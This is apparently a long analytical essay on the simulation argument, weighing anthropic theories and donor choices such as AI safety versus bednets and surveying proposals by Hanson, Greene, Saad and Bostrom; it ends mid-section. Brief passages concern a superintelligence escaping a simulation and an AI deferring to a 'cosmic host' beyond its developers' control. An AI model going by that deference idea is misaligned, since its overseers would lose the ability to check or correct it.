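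He illustrates it with the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday, toss a fair coin and wake her on Monday. If the coin landed heads, they never wake her again. If it landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she doesn't know which day it is. SSA gives heads a probability of one half, because she always knew she would wake up. SIA gives it one third, because two of the three possible awakenings follow tails.

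Armstrong offers her a coupon each time she wakes. The coupon pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She must choose the highest price, *x*, that she would pay for it. She can't tell the awakenings apart, so she will make the same choice each time.

If she adds up the welfare of all her awakened selves, she loses *x* on heads and gains 2(1 − *x*) on tails, because she buys twice. The expected gain is

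½ × (−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2,

so she should pay up to 2/3 of a pound. If she instead averages the welfare of her awakened selves, tails is worth only 1 − *x*, and the expected gain is

½ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*.

She should then pay no more than half a pound. The two prices differ because of what she values. She gave heads and tails a probability of one half in both calculations, even though the first price looks like one she would pay under SIA and the second like one she would pay under SSA.

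Her price also depends on whom she includes in the average. If she includes ten other people, she should pay up to about 65 pence, and as the number grows the price approaches 2/3 of a pound. Armstrong compares this to the way SSA's answers change with the reference class. An averager still has to decide whom to care about, but that choice is a matter of values and may be easier to defend than a claim about whom one "could have been".

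People's choices may therefore reveal little about their credences. Armstrong notes that someone who uses SSA and treats their choice as evidence about what their copies will do usually acts like someone who uses SIA and considers only what their own choice causes. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines whether someone who considers only what their own choice causes could always arrive at the best policy by adopting suitable credences about their own location, including credences that depend on the policy.

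Armstrong applies the theory to the doomsday argument with two more coupons. Event X would ensure humanity's long-term survival, while event Y is equally probable but has nothing to do with survival. You can choose between a coupon that pays £1 if X happens and one that pays £1 if Y happens.

In Bostrom's example, 200 trillion people ever live if humanity survives and 200 billion if it dies out early. Coupon X pays a pound if humanity survives, and coupon Y pays a pound if an unrelated event happens. If both events have a probability of 90%, someone who maximises total welfare is indifferent between the coupons, because a pound adds the same amount to the total in either world. Someone who maximises average welfare divides the pound by the number of people who ever live, so it counts 1,000 times as much if humanity dies out early. X never pays in that case but Y usually does, so they value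 Y about 101 times as highly as X.

Both people give survival a probability of 90%, but the averager places more value on money in a less populated world, so an observer might wrongly think the averager expects doom. Armstrong concludes that the doomsday argument gives us no reason to fear extinction more than the ordinary evidence does. Even the averager's preference almost disappears if the average also includes a vast number of aliens whose existence doesn't depend on us.

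A longtermist who adds up welfare and follows Armstrong's theory can ignore the ceiling that SSA placed on the value of the future. In Bostrom's example, a programme that halves the risk of the short future is again worth 10 trillion extra people, instead of about 2 trillion. An averager may still care little about the programme, simply because adding people with the same quality of life doesn't raise the average. In both cases, whether the vast future is worth pursuing depends on the person's values, not on their credence about their place in history.

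The theory also strengthens the Napoleon reply. Suppose you are sure that there is one unsimulated version of you and 99 simulated ones, and that all of them will choose as you do. If you choose the far-future action, the unsimulated version does too, and is certain to produce the billion units whichever version you are. Tallinn made a similar point in his talk when he said that our physical copies can only mirror what we do. The charge of fanaticism then no longer applies to uncertainty about which copy you are, but it still applies to doubt about whether any unsimulated version of you exists, and to the small chance that one person's efforts will prevent a catastrophe.

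The man in Vassar's remark can't use this defence. If a patient in a mental hospital stops giving orders to imaginary armies, the real Napoleon is unaffected, because their decisions are unconnected.

We may be in an intermediate position, because the simulation argument covers everyone with our kind of experiences, and most of these people need not be exact copies of us. Armstrong extends his theory to people who differ but would all gain by treating their decisions as linked, as long as believing in the link makes it true. He presents this extension as useful, not as a requirement of rationality, and it needs a fair way to divide the gains when people want different things. A causal decision theorist could also give no weight to what other copies do. Anyone who accepts the link has to apply it to near-term help as well, because every simulated copy who makes the same choice would also be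 giving that help.

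## Whether simulations make near-term help matter more

In the Napoleon reply, near-term help counts once, however many simulations there are. But if our simulated copies also choose to help, more simulations mean more help. Tomasik's 2016 essay is the most explicit attempt to quantify this effect. The essay grew out of a simpler argument about extinction.

### Stafforini's argument about extinction

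In *The simulation argument and human extinction*, a post on a utilitarian discussion forum, Stafforini (2013) considered what each of Bostrom's three claims implies about extinction. If almost no civilisations mature, humanity will probably die out soon whatever we do, so averting one disaster gains little. If we are simulated, the simulators would plausibly restart the simulation soon after its people wiped themselves out, so again little would be lost. Extinction is about as bad as utilitarians usually think only if mature civilisations don't run ancestor simulations. Anyone who thinks such civilisations might run them should therefore consider extinction less serious than before.

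This argument alone changes little. In a reply to Stafforini, Aron Vallinder supposed that each of the three claims has a one-third chance of being true. The value of reducing existential risk would then fall only to a third of what it was, so AI safety would still be far ahead of bednets even on Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate. The argument also relies on a guess that the simulators would want to start again.

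Stafforini's post, which got Tomasik thinking about the subject, gave reasons to value the far future less. Tomasik added that the same simulations raise the value of helping now, which makes his argument potentially much stronger.

Tomasik is a negative utilitarian, so he gives priority to reducing suffering, and he would probably prefer that nobody colonised space. He therefore uses spreading an idea, rather than preventing extinction, as his example of a far-future action. The idea is that people shouldn't simulate ecosystems in detail, because the animals in them would suffer. His near-term example is replacing lawns with gravel so that fewer insects live and suffer. The calculation works for other aims too.

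### The ratio of far-future to near-term value

Tomasik measures conscious experience in human life-years and gives less weight to simpler minds. His formula uses five quantities:

- *E* is the amount of experience on Earth in the next century or two.
- *N* is the average amount of experience that a civilisation at our stage will later create, nearly all of it in computers.
- *F* is the share of that later experience that belongs to people and animals in simulations of whole planets at our stage.
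- *T* is how much more it matters to influence a unit of experience in the far future than one today. Future minds may feel things more intensely, and it may be easier to control what they feel.
- *D* is our influence over the far future as a fraction of our influence over the near term.

A real planet at our stage contains *E* units of experience. For each such planet, simulations of planets at that stage contain *F* × *N* units on average. If civilisations simulate each species about as often as it really occurs, the chance that we are not in a simulation is *E* ÷ (*E* + *FN*).

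A far-future action is worth *N* × *T* × *D* if we are unsimulated. Tomasik assumes that it is worth nothing in a simulation, because a far future would usually take too much computing power to simulate. A near-term action is worth *E* in either case, provided that the simulation lasts a few decades. To get the ratio of far-future to near-term value, we multiply the far-future value by the chance that we are unsimulated, then divide by *E*. This simplifies to

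*T* × *D* ÷ (*E*/*N* + *F*).

A larger future makes *E*/*N* smaller, but this raises the ratio only until *E*/*N* is small compared with *F*. Tomasik suggests that *E*/*N* may be below 10⁻³⁰. If *F* is one in a million, *E*/*N* is negligible and the ratio is *T* × *D* ÷ *F*. A future 1,000 times larger would then leave the ratio unchanged, because the chance that we are unsimulated would fall by the same factor.

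Tomasik illustrates this with a picture of four civilisations, one of them on the real Earth. Their computers produce 26 squares of experience, an average of 6.5 per civilisation. Each square contains as much experience as the Earth does in the near term, so *N* is 6.5 times *E*. Three of the squares are simulated Earths, so one Earth in four is real. The ratio is therefore ¼ × 6.5 × *T* × *D*, or about 1.6 × *T* × *D*.

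If future experience matters as much as present experience and we can influence both equally well, the far-future action is 1.6 times as good as the near-term one. If we have only half as much influence over the far future, the ratio falls to 0.8 and the near-term action is better. Without the three simulated Earths, the far-future action would be more than three times as good even with half the influence.

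### Why good deeds repeat across copies

The calculation so far uses SSA and treats you as one person who might be simulated. Tomasik also repeats the calculation in the spirit of anthropic decision theory, by choosing for all your copies together. He defines a copy as anything whose high-level decision-making mirrors yours, so that it decides whatever you decide. A copy needs the same sensory inputs as you for a while, but the rest of its world can differ.

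In the picture, there are four copies of you, one on each Earth. If you choose the near-term action, each copy helps its own Earth, for a total of 4*E*. If you choose the far-future action, all four copies attempt it, but only the one on the real Earth has a far future to improve, so the total is 6.5*E* × *T* × *D*. Both totals are four times those in the SSA calculation because you are choosing for all four copies, so the ratio of far-future to near-term value is again about 1.6 × *T* × *D*.

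If *E*/*N* is 10⁻³⁰ and *F* is one in a million, there are 10²⁴ simulated Earths for every real one. If a copy of you on each of them donates a bednet whenever you do, your decision delivers 10²⁴ bednets, so near-term help also has astronomical value.

The copies need not match exactly. Tomasik gets the same ratio if all simulated people decide alike but differently from unsimulated people, and also if each simulated person decides differently from the others. He hasn't checked every case. Near-term help looks even better if we have simulated copies but no unsimulated ones, perhaps because the simulators invented our laws of physics, and worse if human brains are too complicated for anyone to simulate accurately.

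### Tomasik's estimates

Tomasik sets *D* at 0.001, which combines two discounts. One is a factor of ten, because it is harder to know which actions help the far future. He thinks someone might be 75% confident that a project will soon reduce the number of wild animals, which is 50 percentage points more than the chance that it will increase the number. On many questions about the far future, he would be only 53% confident, a difference of 6 points. The other is a factor of 100, because later generations or an advanced AI may override whatever we achieve. He allows that this discount may be too large for preventing extinction, because survival doesn't depend on later generations keeping our values.

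He sets *T* at 10,000, which would be right if an expected 0.01% of future experience were 100 million times as intense as ours. He sets *F* at one in a million by assuming that ancestor simulations make up one part in 10,000 of all future experience and that 1% of these cover the period just before space colonisation. One part in 10,000 is higher than he thinks likely, but a 0.05% chance that civilisations devote 20% of their resources to such simulations would be enough to make it the expected share.

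With these numbers, the ratio is 10,000 × 0.001 ÷ 0.000001, or ten million. Helping the far future still matters far more than helping in the near term, but by a much smaller factor than if we could rule out simulations. If *F* were zero and *E*/*N* were 10⁻³⁰, the ratio would be 10³¹.

Different guesses give very different answers. If *D* is one in a million and *F* is one in 100, the ratio is 1. If *D* and *F* stay the same and *T* is 1, because future experience is no more intense than ours, near-term help is 10,000 times better. One in a million may look pessimistic for *D*, and even people who have never heard of the simulation argument disagree about this number. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* builds two models to assess the objection that far-future effects may be too unpredictable to determine what we should do, however important the far future is.

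We can also apply the formula to Greaves and MacAskill's donor, whose $100 reduces the chance of losing the whole future by one in a trillion if spent on AI safety. Spent on bednets, it saves 0.025 lives, or about three trillionths of the roughly 8 billion people now alive. *D* is therefore about one third, much higher than Tomasik's figure. If all lives count equally, *T* is 1. The table shows how many times better AI safety is than bednets, counting only its benefits to future people.

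| Share of future lives in simulations of our time (*F*) | 10¹⁴ future lives | 10²⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 40 trillion |
| One in a million | about 4,000 | 320,000 |
| One in 100 | 32 | 32 |

In the last row, the size of the future no longer matters. AI safety remains better than bednets unless simulations of our time contain at least about a third of all future lives. But if Greaves and MacAskill's guess about our influence is 1,000 times too high, bednets are better on the larger estimate once that share passes about one in 3,000.

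### Uncertainty about how many simulations there are

Both of Tomasik's methods give the same ratio when we know *F*. They can disagree enormously when we don't.

Suppose there is a 99% chance that nobody ever simulates planets like ours and a 1% chance that *F* is one in 10,000. The average value of *F* is then one in a million, as in Tomasik's estimate. If you choose for all your copies, so many of them exist in the 1% case that near-term help has a huge expected value, and the ratio is again ten million. If you instead use SSA, include only people like us in the reference class and consider only what your own choice causes, you think you are about 99% likely to be unsimulated. Your near-term help then counts once, and the ratio is about 10³¹.

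SIA gives ten million even if you count only the effects of your own choice, because it makes the world with many simulations much more probable. So people who agree on Tomasik's numbers can disagree by a factor of 10²⁴ about how much simulations matter. The Napoleon reply works best for someone who uses SSA and ignores what their copies do. Tomasik concedes that the reply might work for people who identify with only one of their copies, but he thinks identifying that way is a mistake.

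His method therefore doesn't require much confidence in the simulation argument. He says a credence of 1%, or even 0.01%, is enough. If we lower the 1% in the example to 0.01%, the far future's lead grows only from ten million to a billion.

This also makes the argument awkward for anyone who prefers bednets because they distrust tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. It relies on a small chance that near-term help is repeated an enormous number of times. People who refuse to act on such chances may have other good reasons to buy bednets, but this argument shouldn't persuade them. Tomasik replies that his argument is not a strong instance of Pascal's mugging, because advanced civilisations are reasonably likely to run many simulations of people on Earth.

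### Objections to the model

One objection is that simulations might last long enough to have far futures of their own. Tomasik replies that the formula already accounts for this, because the period before space colonisation is a tiny share of a simulation that runs through a civilisation's whole history, so *F* is close to zero. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, people now alive are about one in 100 trillion of everyone who will ever live. If all simulations were full-length, *F* could not be much larger than that, and the far future would keep nearly all its advantage.

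Tomasik expects most simulations to be short, just as most computer processes and companies are short-lived. Short simulations take less computation, and simulators may be especially interested in the period just before a civilisation spreads through space because so much depends on it. This is plausible, but the argument works only if short simulations make up a substantial share of all future experience, and even a large number of them may not. A million simulations of everyone now alive would contain about 10¹⁶ lives, which is only one in 100 million if the future contains 10²⁴ lives.

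It also matters whether that share stays constant as the future grows. If simulators want a fixed number of simulations for scientific research, a civilisation with more computing power will devote a smaller share of it to them, and a larger future will again strengthen the case for far-future work. Tomasik accepts that *F* might therefore become extremely small, but guesses that it would not fall below about 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻²⁰, because some civilisations would value ancestor simulations for their own sake. With his other estimates, an *F* of 10⁻²⁰ would make the far future 10²¹ times as important as the near term.

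Simulated people might also not be conscious, in which case near-term help would do nothing for them. Tomasik answers that most minds in a very large future would probably be digital, so anyone who doubts that digital minds can be conscious should also lower their estimate of the far future's value. This is a good answer to a general doubt about digital minds, but a weaker one if simulators populate their Earths with crude imitations of people while other digital minds are fully conscious. *F* should then include only the conscious people and animals in the simulations, and could be much smaller.

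Some simulations might contain just one conscious mind, or a few. Robin Hanson imagined a simulation of a party at the turn of the millennium, with nobody outside the building. If a guest decides to walk around the city, the simulators erase the people at the party and create new ones in the street. Helping the poor in Ethiopia would be pointless in such a simulation, because Ethiopia would not be simulated. The computing power needed to simulate everyone's mind could instead run about seven billion simulations of a single mind, so these small simulations might be far more common.

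Tomasik doubts that simulations containing only you are common enough to matter much. Simulators who create only you are probably much rarer than those who create a wide range of people. It would also be hard to imitate your friends convincingly without simulating them, and the same is true of their friends. He wonders whether small simulations without wild animals might be 5 or 20 times as numerous as full ones.

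But even a much larger number would not change the choice between AI safety and bednets, because neither does any good in a simulation of one party. Such simulations do give us a reason to help people we can see. Tomasik calls this perhaps the first good justification for giving slightly more moral weight to those near us.

Another objection is that duplicates don't add value. If 1,000 copies of you help 1,000 copies of the same person, perhaps this is no better than helping one person once. In the 2018 version of the essay, Tomasik notes that this view would also reduce the value of a repetitive far future, but probably by less, because future civilisations might deliberately make minds different. He rejects the view because it could imply that the same horrible death is less bad for two identical twins with similar lives than for two very different people. He also expects simulations to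 differ in small details, so the people in them might not be exact duplicates.

Some of Tomasik's own projects could backfire, because reducing the number of wild animals could lower the computing power needed to simulate each Earth. Simulators might then run more Earths, each containing suffering animals. In the 2018 version, he supposes that soil, water and other lifeless matter use 99% of the computing power. Halving plant growth would then save only 0.5%. More humane slaughter of farm animals would hardly change the computing power needed, so it avoids the problem.

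Despite his calculation, Tomasik personally favoured a mixture of near-term projects, far-future projects and research on questions like this one. He thought someone who simply maximised expected value might still do mostly far-future work.

### When AI safety is also near-term help

Tomasik admits he is pretending that each action helps either the near term or the far future. The division works especially badly for AI safety. If an AI might kill everyone within a few years, preventing that saves people who are alive now. It also saves them in a simulation, if the simulation continues, and the benefit repeats across copies as it does with bednets.

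On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 spent on AI safety saves about 0.008 lives among people now alive, if the catastrophe would happen during their lifetimes. The same money spent on bednets would save 0.025 lives. So even if we are certainly in a simulation with no far future, a donor who chooses AI safety still does about a third as much good as one who chooses bednets.

Those figures assume a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. At 1%, the lowest of the expert estimates that Greaves and MacAskill report, the same money would save about 0.08 present lives if it still removed the same proportion of the risk. AI safety would then be three times as good as bednets without counting any future people. The two break even at a risk of about 0.3%. Above that, the donor has the same reason to choose AI safety whether or not we are simulated and whatever the size of *F*. This result depends on the guess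 that a billion dollars would remove 1% of the risk.

It also depends on when the danger comes, since a catastrophe a century from now would kill almost nobody alive today. Forecasters in 2026 still disagree about whether AI powerful enough to cause one is a few years or several decades away. But the donor can break even without accepting the shortest forecasts. A 10% credence that such AI arrives within ten years, multiplied by a 3% chance that it would then kill everyone, gives the required 0.3%.

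The overlap disappears if the simulation ends before the catastrophe would have happened. Work to prevent the catastrophe then saves nobody, while a child saved by a bednet today still gains the years until the simulation stops. This could be a serious problem if simulations tend to stop when advanced AI arrives.

Some work on AI is meant almost entirely for future people, such as trying to influence which values govern space or how civilisations treat digital minds centuries from now. Tomasik's argument applies fully to this work. A funder who accepted the argument might therefore keep spending the same amount on AI but move some of it towards preventing disasters in the next few years.

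The interests of present and future people can also conflict over speed. Given the life expectancies in Bostrom's 2026 calculation, people now alive would gain from launching superintelligence even at a 97% risk of immediate death, if only life expectancy mattered and waiting could not make the launch safer. But a delay that reduced the risk even slightly would be well worth it for the far future. Someone who gave more weight to present people because of the simulation argument might therefore support safety research but oppose a long pause. However, a simulation that ended within decades would not give anyone centuries of extra life, so someone who expects to be in such a simulation has much less reason to hurry.

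## Proposals for acting with simulators in mind

If we live in a simulation, what we do might affect how long it runs or how its creators treat us. Several authors have therefore based practical advice on guesses about why anyone would simulate a world like ours.

### Hanson's advice for life in front of an audience

In *How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson (2001) assumes that we have ordinary wishes, such as living long and being well thought of. He guesses at the simulators' aims from the reasons people make simulations today. He expects some historical simulations to serve research but thinks perhaps the vast majority would be for entertainment. Each piece of his advice depends on a separate assumption about the simulators.

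| Advice | Assumption about simulators |
|---|---|
| Live more for today and care less about humanity's future | They rarely run a simulation through all of history |
| Care less about people far away | They fill in distant people with crude imitations or old recordings |
| Be dramatic | They watch for entertainment |
| Take part in pivotal events and try to keep them going | They are most interested in turning points |
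| Keep famous people happy | They play famous people themselves and quit when bored |
| Live a praiseworthy life | They reward and punish the people they simulate |
| Make the world look likely to become rich | They prefer worlds that resemble their own past |

If simulators reproduced the whole of history faithfully, including its future, almost none of this advice would apply.

The advice to live for today, be near pivotal events and make the world look likely to become rich is hard to apply to AI. Someone who lives for today will spend less on long-term safety. Someone who wants to be near pivotal events might join a company building advanced AI, but might also try to delay its arrival, since the simulation could stop soon afterward. Making the world look likely to become rich presumably means building the AI.

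In a mailing-list reply, Hanson (2001) quoted Hal Finney, who had counted 21 "if"s in the essay and complained that everything depended on the simulators' motives. In *Life's a sim and then you're deleted*, a *New Scientist* article by Brooks (2002), Bostrom said that anyone who changed their life because of this "would be a mad loony".

The advice has a problem even if the simulators are copying their own past. The original Hanson would then have written the same essay, and his readers would have reacted to it in some way. Simulators who want an accurate copy would want us to react as those readers did, which gives us no reason to try to be entertaining.

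### Shutdown as an existential risk

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) lists the end of our simulation among the ways humanity could suddenly go extinct. It ranks shutdown third in rough order of probability, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology and nuclear war, and just ahead of a badly programmed superintelligence. Bostrom offered this order mainly as a basis for discussion, but he thought it would be intellectually dishonest to omit shutdown unless somebody refuted the simulation argument. The entry assumes only that simulators can stop a simulation, whether because of something we do or for reasons of their own.

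Someone could accept this ranking and still do nothing because they think people inside a simulation can't influence when it ends. Saad (2023) replies in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* that the risk of a shutdown matters even if we can't influence it, because that risk makes the far future less valuable. If simulators have a one-in-1,000 chance of stopping our world each year, we can expect about 1,000 more years, however long the Earth stays habitable. But this risk lowers the value of the future only if we are simulated, so Saad's argument doesn't answer the Napoleon reply.

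Saad also thinks that we may be able to influence when a simulation ends. His report, which he wrote for the Sentience Institute, lists several things that might prompt simulators to stop:

- We use too much computing power.
- Our world contains something they find morally intolerable, such as great suffering.
- We stop being interesting to them.
- We win, if the simulation is a game.
- We discover that we are simulated.
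- We create a superintelligence, or come close to it.

Saad notes that someone who expected the future to contain more bad than good might welcome shutdown. But he warns that trying to trigger it early could still be a grave mistake, because waiting leaves time for a better option to appear.

### Greene's case against building ancestor simulations

The philosopher Preston Greene argues that we should not build ancestor simulations, because doing so could get us switched off.

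Simulations within simulations demand more and more computing power. Greene calls this the "hanging problem", after programs that hang because they never finish. Programmers today usually terminate such programs, but simulators could instead modify the simulation, perhaps by changing the laws of physics so that simulation computers don't work, or by changing people so that they don't want to build them.

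But modification would spoil many kinds of research. If the simulators want to know what would have happened had history gone differently, they need people and physics to behave as they really would. Such research also takes a huge number of simulations, while entertainment may need only one. Greene therefore assumes that we are at least as likely to be in a research simulation as in one made for entertainment.

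He works out what to do with the example of Margaret, a computer scientist whose new program will run millions of simulations of her own past. To prevent endless nesting, it terminates any run in which the simulated Margaret decides to use her own copy of the program. Greene gives a value of 1 to using the program if she is unsimulated, −1 to using it if she is simulated, and 0 to leaving it alone. If *p* is the probability that she is simulated, the expected value of using it is

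(1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*,

so she should use it only if *p* is below one half.

The difficulty is that *p* depends on what she decides. Her simulated copies have the same reasons she does, so they will probably make the same choice. If she uses the program, the unsimulated Margaret probably did too, which means there are millions of simulated Margarets and *p* is close to 1. If she doesn't, there are probably no simulated Margarets.

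Under evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about the world, she should therefore not use the program. Causal decision theory, which is based only on a choice's effects, may give no stable answer, because the program looks more dangerous as she becomes surer that she will use it and safer as she becomes surer that she won't. Greene thinks using the program is intuitively irrational.

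We can't be as sure as Margaret that nested simulations lead to termination, but we have far more to lose. If the end of our world would be a million times as bad as ancestor simulations would be good, running them makes sense only if the chance that they would end our world is below about one in a million. Greene relies on a rule he finds in ordinary science, that we should not run an experiment unless it is extremely unlikely to destroy us. He says that if physicists had found even a 0.001% chance that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy us, continuing the work would have required extreme rewards.

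The best objection is that this reasoning would forbid too much. A growing population, trips to other planets and every new computer also increase the computing power the simulators need. Greene replies that these need a limited and roughly predictable amount, while nested simulations can multiply without end. But simulators could let us run some simulations and stop us only when we used too much computing power. On Bostrom's lower estimate, simulating the brains of today's 8 billion people takes about 10²⁴ operations per second. If we ran one such simulation at normal speed, it would therefore only about double the computing power needed to simulate us. Greene answers that we couldn't know how many levels the simulators allow. He also relies on Bostrom's claim that people about to run ancestor simulations should conclude that they are simulated, a claim Thomas rejects.

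The question could become practical. Saad gives a 60% probability that large simulations with conscious inhabitants will become feasible within a century if technological progress continues, and a 25% probability that people won't run them on a large scale even if they are feasible. Together these estimates imply a 45% chance that people will run them on a large scale. He adds that safety concerns could increase the pressure to build large simulations, because companies may want to test a superintelligent AI in a simulation before releasing it.

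### Greene's case against looking for evidence

Greene also argues against experiments to find out whether we are simulated. In 2012, physicists at the University of Washington suggested that a simulation with finite resources would divide space and time into small units, which might leave traces in high-energy cosmic rays.

Greene compares a search for these traces to testing whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. The physicists would probably find nothing, which would tell them very little because many simulations would leave no visible traces. Nearly all the value of the search must therefore come from the chance of finding that we are simulated. But that discovery could change the course of history and ruin a simulation designed to study, say, how world wars affect political systems, and the simulators might then end it.

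To put this as a formula, let *s* be the probability of the shocking result, *k* the value of the knowledge, *t* the probability that the simulators would respond by ending our world, and *L* the loss if they did. If we ignore the small value of finding nothing, the expected value of the search is

*s* × (*k* − *tL*).

A small *s* brings the expected value closer to zero but can't turn a negative value into a positive one. So a physicist can't defend the search by saying it will almost certainly find nothing. If *L* is a million times *k*, the search is worthwhile only if *t* is below one in a million.

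Greene says the most common objection to his argument is that it is Pascal's Wager, which holds that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. He replies that his argument uses only finite values, so the dispute is about ordinary probabilities. That is fair, but nobody can estimate *t* precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below one in a million.

A better objection is that simulators have easier remedies. They could rewind the simulation or edit memories, as Bostrom described, or they could make the experiment show nothing, as it presumably would in an unsimulated world. Hanson thought that too little talk of simulations might even be a problem, if many people in the original history believed that they were simulated. Saad cites two other replies to Greene, by Alexander (2019) and by Braddon-Mitchell and Latham (2022), as giving reasons to think that awareness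 of being simulated is not a risk.

### Simulations that end when advanced AI arrives

Simulators may have a special interest in the arrival of advanced AI, and also a reason to end the simulation at that point. Robert Bradbury, quoted by Hanson (2001) in another mailing-list message, wondered whether simulators want to see how many ways civilisations can "crash and burn" at the singularity, the point at which technological progress becomes explosive. They might also want to know what leads some civilisations to give up the technology. In the same discussion, Bostrom (2001) thought that simulators would often end a simulation when its people became far more advanced, because it would then take more resources to run. Saad adds that they might fear a superintelligence could escape the simulation.

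*Our Reality*, an online post, turns this suggestion into a full theory. It claims that our world is probably a simulation run by a paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence that devotes all the resources it can get to a goal we would consider worthless. As it spreads through space, it may meet rival superintelligences, so it wants to know their likely goals and how many resources to put into defence. There are far fewer possible kinds of evolved species than of superintelligence, so it simulates many species to see which superintelligence each one builds. The post predicts that our simulation will end or restart once humans lose control to a superintelligence or ensure that they never create one.

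The post takes the fact that we live so close to the arrival of advanced AI as evidence for this. About 8 billion of the 100 billion people born so far are alive today, so this fact favours simulations of our own period over simulations of all human history so far by about 12 to one. That is useful evidence but far from decisive. The post also counts its readers' interest in AI as evidence, but people without that interest would be unlikely to read it.

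The theory requires these simulations to contain a large share of all conscious people like us. The post admits that a superintelligence might be able to predict its rivals without simulating anyone, and that simulations that use little compute might contain no conscious people. One commenter points out that engineers don't simulate cars molecule by molecule, so a rough model of human society might be enough to predict what kind of AI humans would build. This is the strongest objection, because a simulator that wants many runs has a strong reason to keep each one simple.

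Another commenter recommends pausing AI development because a pause would delay the whole simulation. If our world ends when superintelligence arrives, each year of delay gives everyone another year of life, even if nobody uses the time to make AI safer. Research on controlling superintelligence wouldn't help, because the simulation would end even if the research succeeded. A permanent ban might not help either, since on this theory the simulator would have nothing left to learn and could end the simulation.

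A person would need great confidence in the theory to act on this reason alone. If the launch has no other dangers, the break-even risk of about 97% from Bostrom's 2026 figures also applies here for someone who cares only about living longer.

Another commenter, who had once suggested something similar, said the idea was "not really decision-relevant". They argued that a simulation is most useful if it has the same physics as the unsimulated world, so the same actions should be right in both. But this doesn't follow if the simulation stops when the unsimulated world would continue, because a delay is then worth different amounts in each.

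People have continued to write about the idea. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, a post from July 2025, links to *Our Reality*. An AI that is unsure whether it is simulated might also act with more restraint.

### Saad's salvation simulations

Saad suggests setting up a fund to pay for what he calls salvation simulations once they become feasible. The people in them would be safe from catastrophe but would have misleading evidence that they were in danger. If civilisations like ours tend to run many of these simulations, people with our evidence are probably living in one. Evidence that we will run them is therefore evidence that we are safe.

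Suppose there are 100 unsimulated civilisations at our stage, and 50 will survive the arrival of advanced AI. If each survivor runs 100 salvation simulations, there are 5,100 civilisations that look like ours from the inside, and 5,050 of them are safe. Our chance of being safe rises from 50% to 99%, although 50 unsimulated civilisations still die.

This proposal assumes that other civilisations like ours will tend to do what we do, and it requires no guess about the motives of strangers. But the fund can't cause us to be in a safe simulation. Evidential decision theory will tend to favour the fund because setting it up would be evidence that we are in one, while causal decision theory will tend to reject it if the money has any other use. Saad thinks the idea matters even to people who don't accept evidential decision theory.

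The fund would also compete for money with work that prevents catastrophes. Suppose it took so much from AI safety that only 40 of the 100 unsimulated civilisations survived. Then 4,040 of the 4,100 civilisations that look like ours would be safe, so our chance of safety would fall only from 99.0% to 98.5%. But ten more unsimulated civilisations would have died and lost whatever futures they might have had. Anyone who cares about those futures should reject the trade, even though it would hardly change the evidence about their own safety.

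### Bostrom's cosmic host

We might also have reason to consider powerful beings who are not simulating us. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024), an unfinished draft, uses "cosmic host" to mean the being or beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They could be simulators, galactic civilisations, superintelligences or gods. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, because there are several ways it could. We may be simulated, the universe may be large enough to contain very advanced civilisations somewhere, or there may be many universes.

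The host may care about what happens in places it can't reach. Bostrom suggests that it could influence the people there by predicting how they will act and adjusting what it does in places they care about. The host's members may also have developed shared norms, either because advanced civilisations come to want similar things or because they find ways to cooperate. He also allows that nearly all the AIs that civilisations fail to align might be misaligned in the same direction.

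Bostrom concludes that we have reason to build a superintelligence that becomes a good cosmic citizen, one that cooperates with others, respects the host's norms, and does not insist that human values prevail at all costs. Some of his reasons are prudential, since the host might affect our interests, and others are moral. If you share a sleeping compartment on a train with people who have all asked to keep the window open, you may have a duty to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it. The host may also understand morality better than we do.

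The proposal assumes that the host exists, has reasonably consistent norms and cares about the AI we build, and that we or the AI can work out those norms. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that it relies on poorly grounded assumptions about what advanced AIs and aliens want and how similarly they think. The simulation argument might persuade us that we have a simulator, but we can't learn anything about shared norms from it.

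Developers who told an AI to defer to beings nobody had met could also lose control of it, because they would find it hard to tell whether it was following those beings' norms or had misjudged them. A more cautious proposal in Bostrom's draft is to preserve our options until we or our successors know more, although this works only if our successors are willing to follow the norms they discover.

### Which proposals would change AI policy

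Bostrom's proposal would change AI policy most directly, because developers would have to design a superintelligence to respect the interests of beings outside the Earth. The cautious version would change much less, since people who worry about locking in the wrong values already want to keep options open. Saad's fund would take money from ordinary safety work. Greene's argument would rule out testing AI in simulated societies of conscious people, but it would not affect most other AI research.

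Hanson's essay gives no consistent advice about AI, and a physicist who cancelled a search for traces of a simulation in cosmic rays would not affect AI policy.

The warning that superintelligence could trigger a shutdown may either add to existing caution or change policy, depending on how probable a person thinks a shutdown is. Suppose someone who already puts the risk of catastrophe from superintelligence at 5% also thinks there is a 20% chance that we are simulated and, if we are, a 10% chance that superintelligence would end the simulation. The possibility of a shutdown then adds about two percentage points to the risk of building superintelligence, which is one more reason to go slowly. If they raised the 10% to 90%, they would have good reason to spend less on alignment research and more on delay.

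## The objection that the implications are unknowable or cancel out

Most proposals for living in a simulation depend on what the simulators want. A common response is that nobody knows what they want, so we should carry on as before. People who say this may have any of three claims in mind:

- We have no evidence about the simulators' aims.
- For every aim that favours an action, there is an equally likely aim that counts against it, so the effects cancel.
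- Whatever the simulators want, the best way to predict events is to study the world we see, so ordinary plans stand.

These three claims are distinct, but they are easy to confuse because all of them seem to support changing nothing. A lack of evidence doesn't show that effects cancel, just as knowing nothing about two sealed boxes doesn't show that they weigh the same. Saying that two probabilities are equal is a precise claim that needs a reason. The claim about prediction concerns what happens inside the simulation and doesn't settle when the simulation ends.

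### Bostrom's advice

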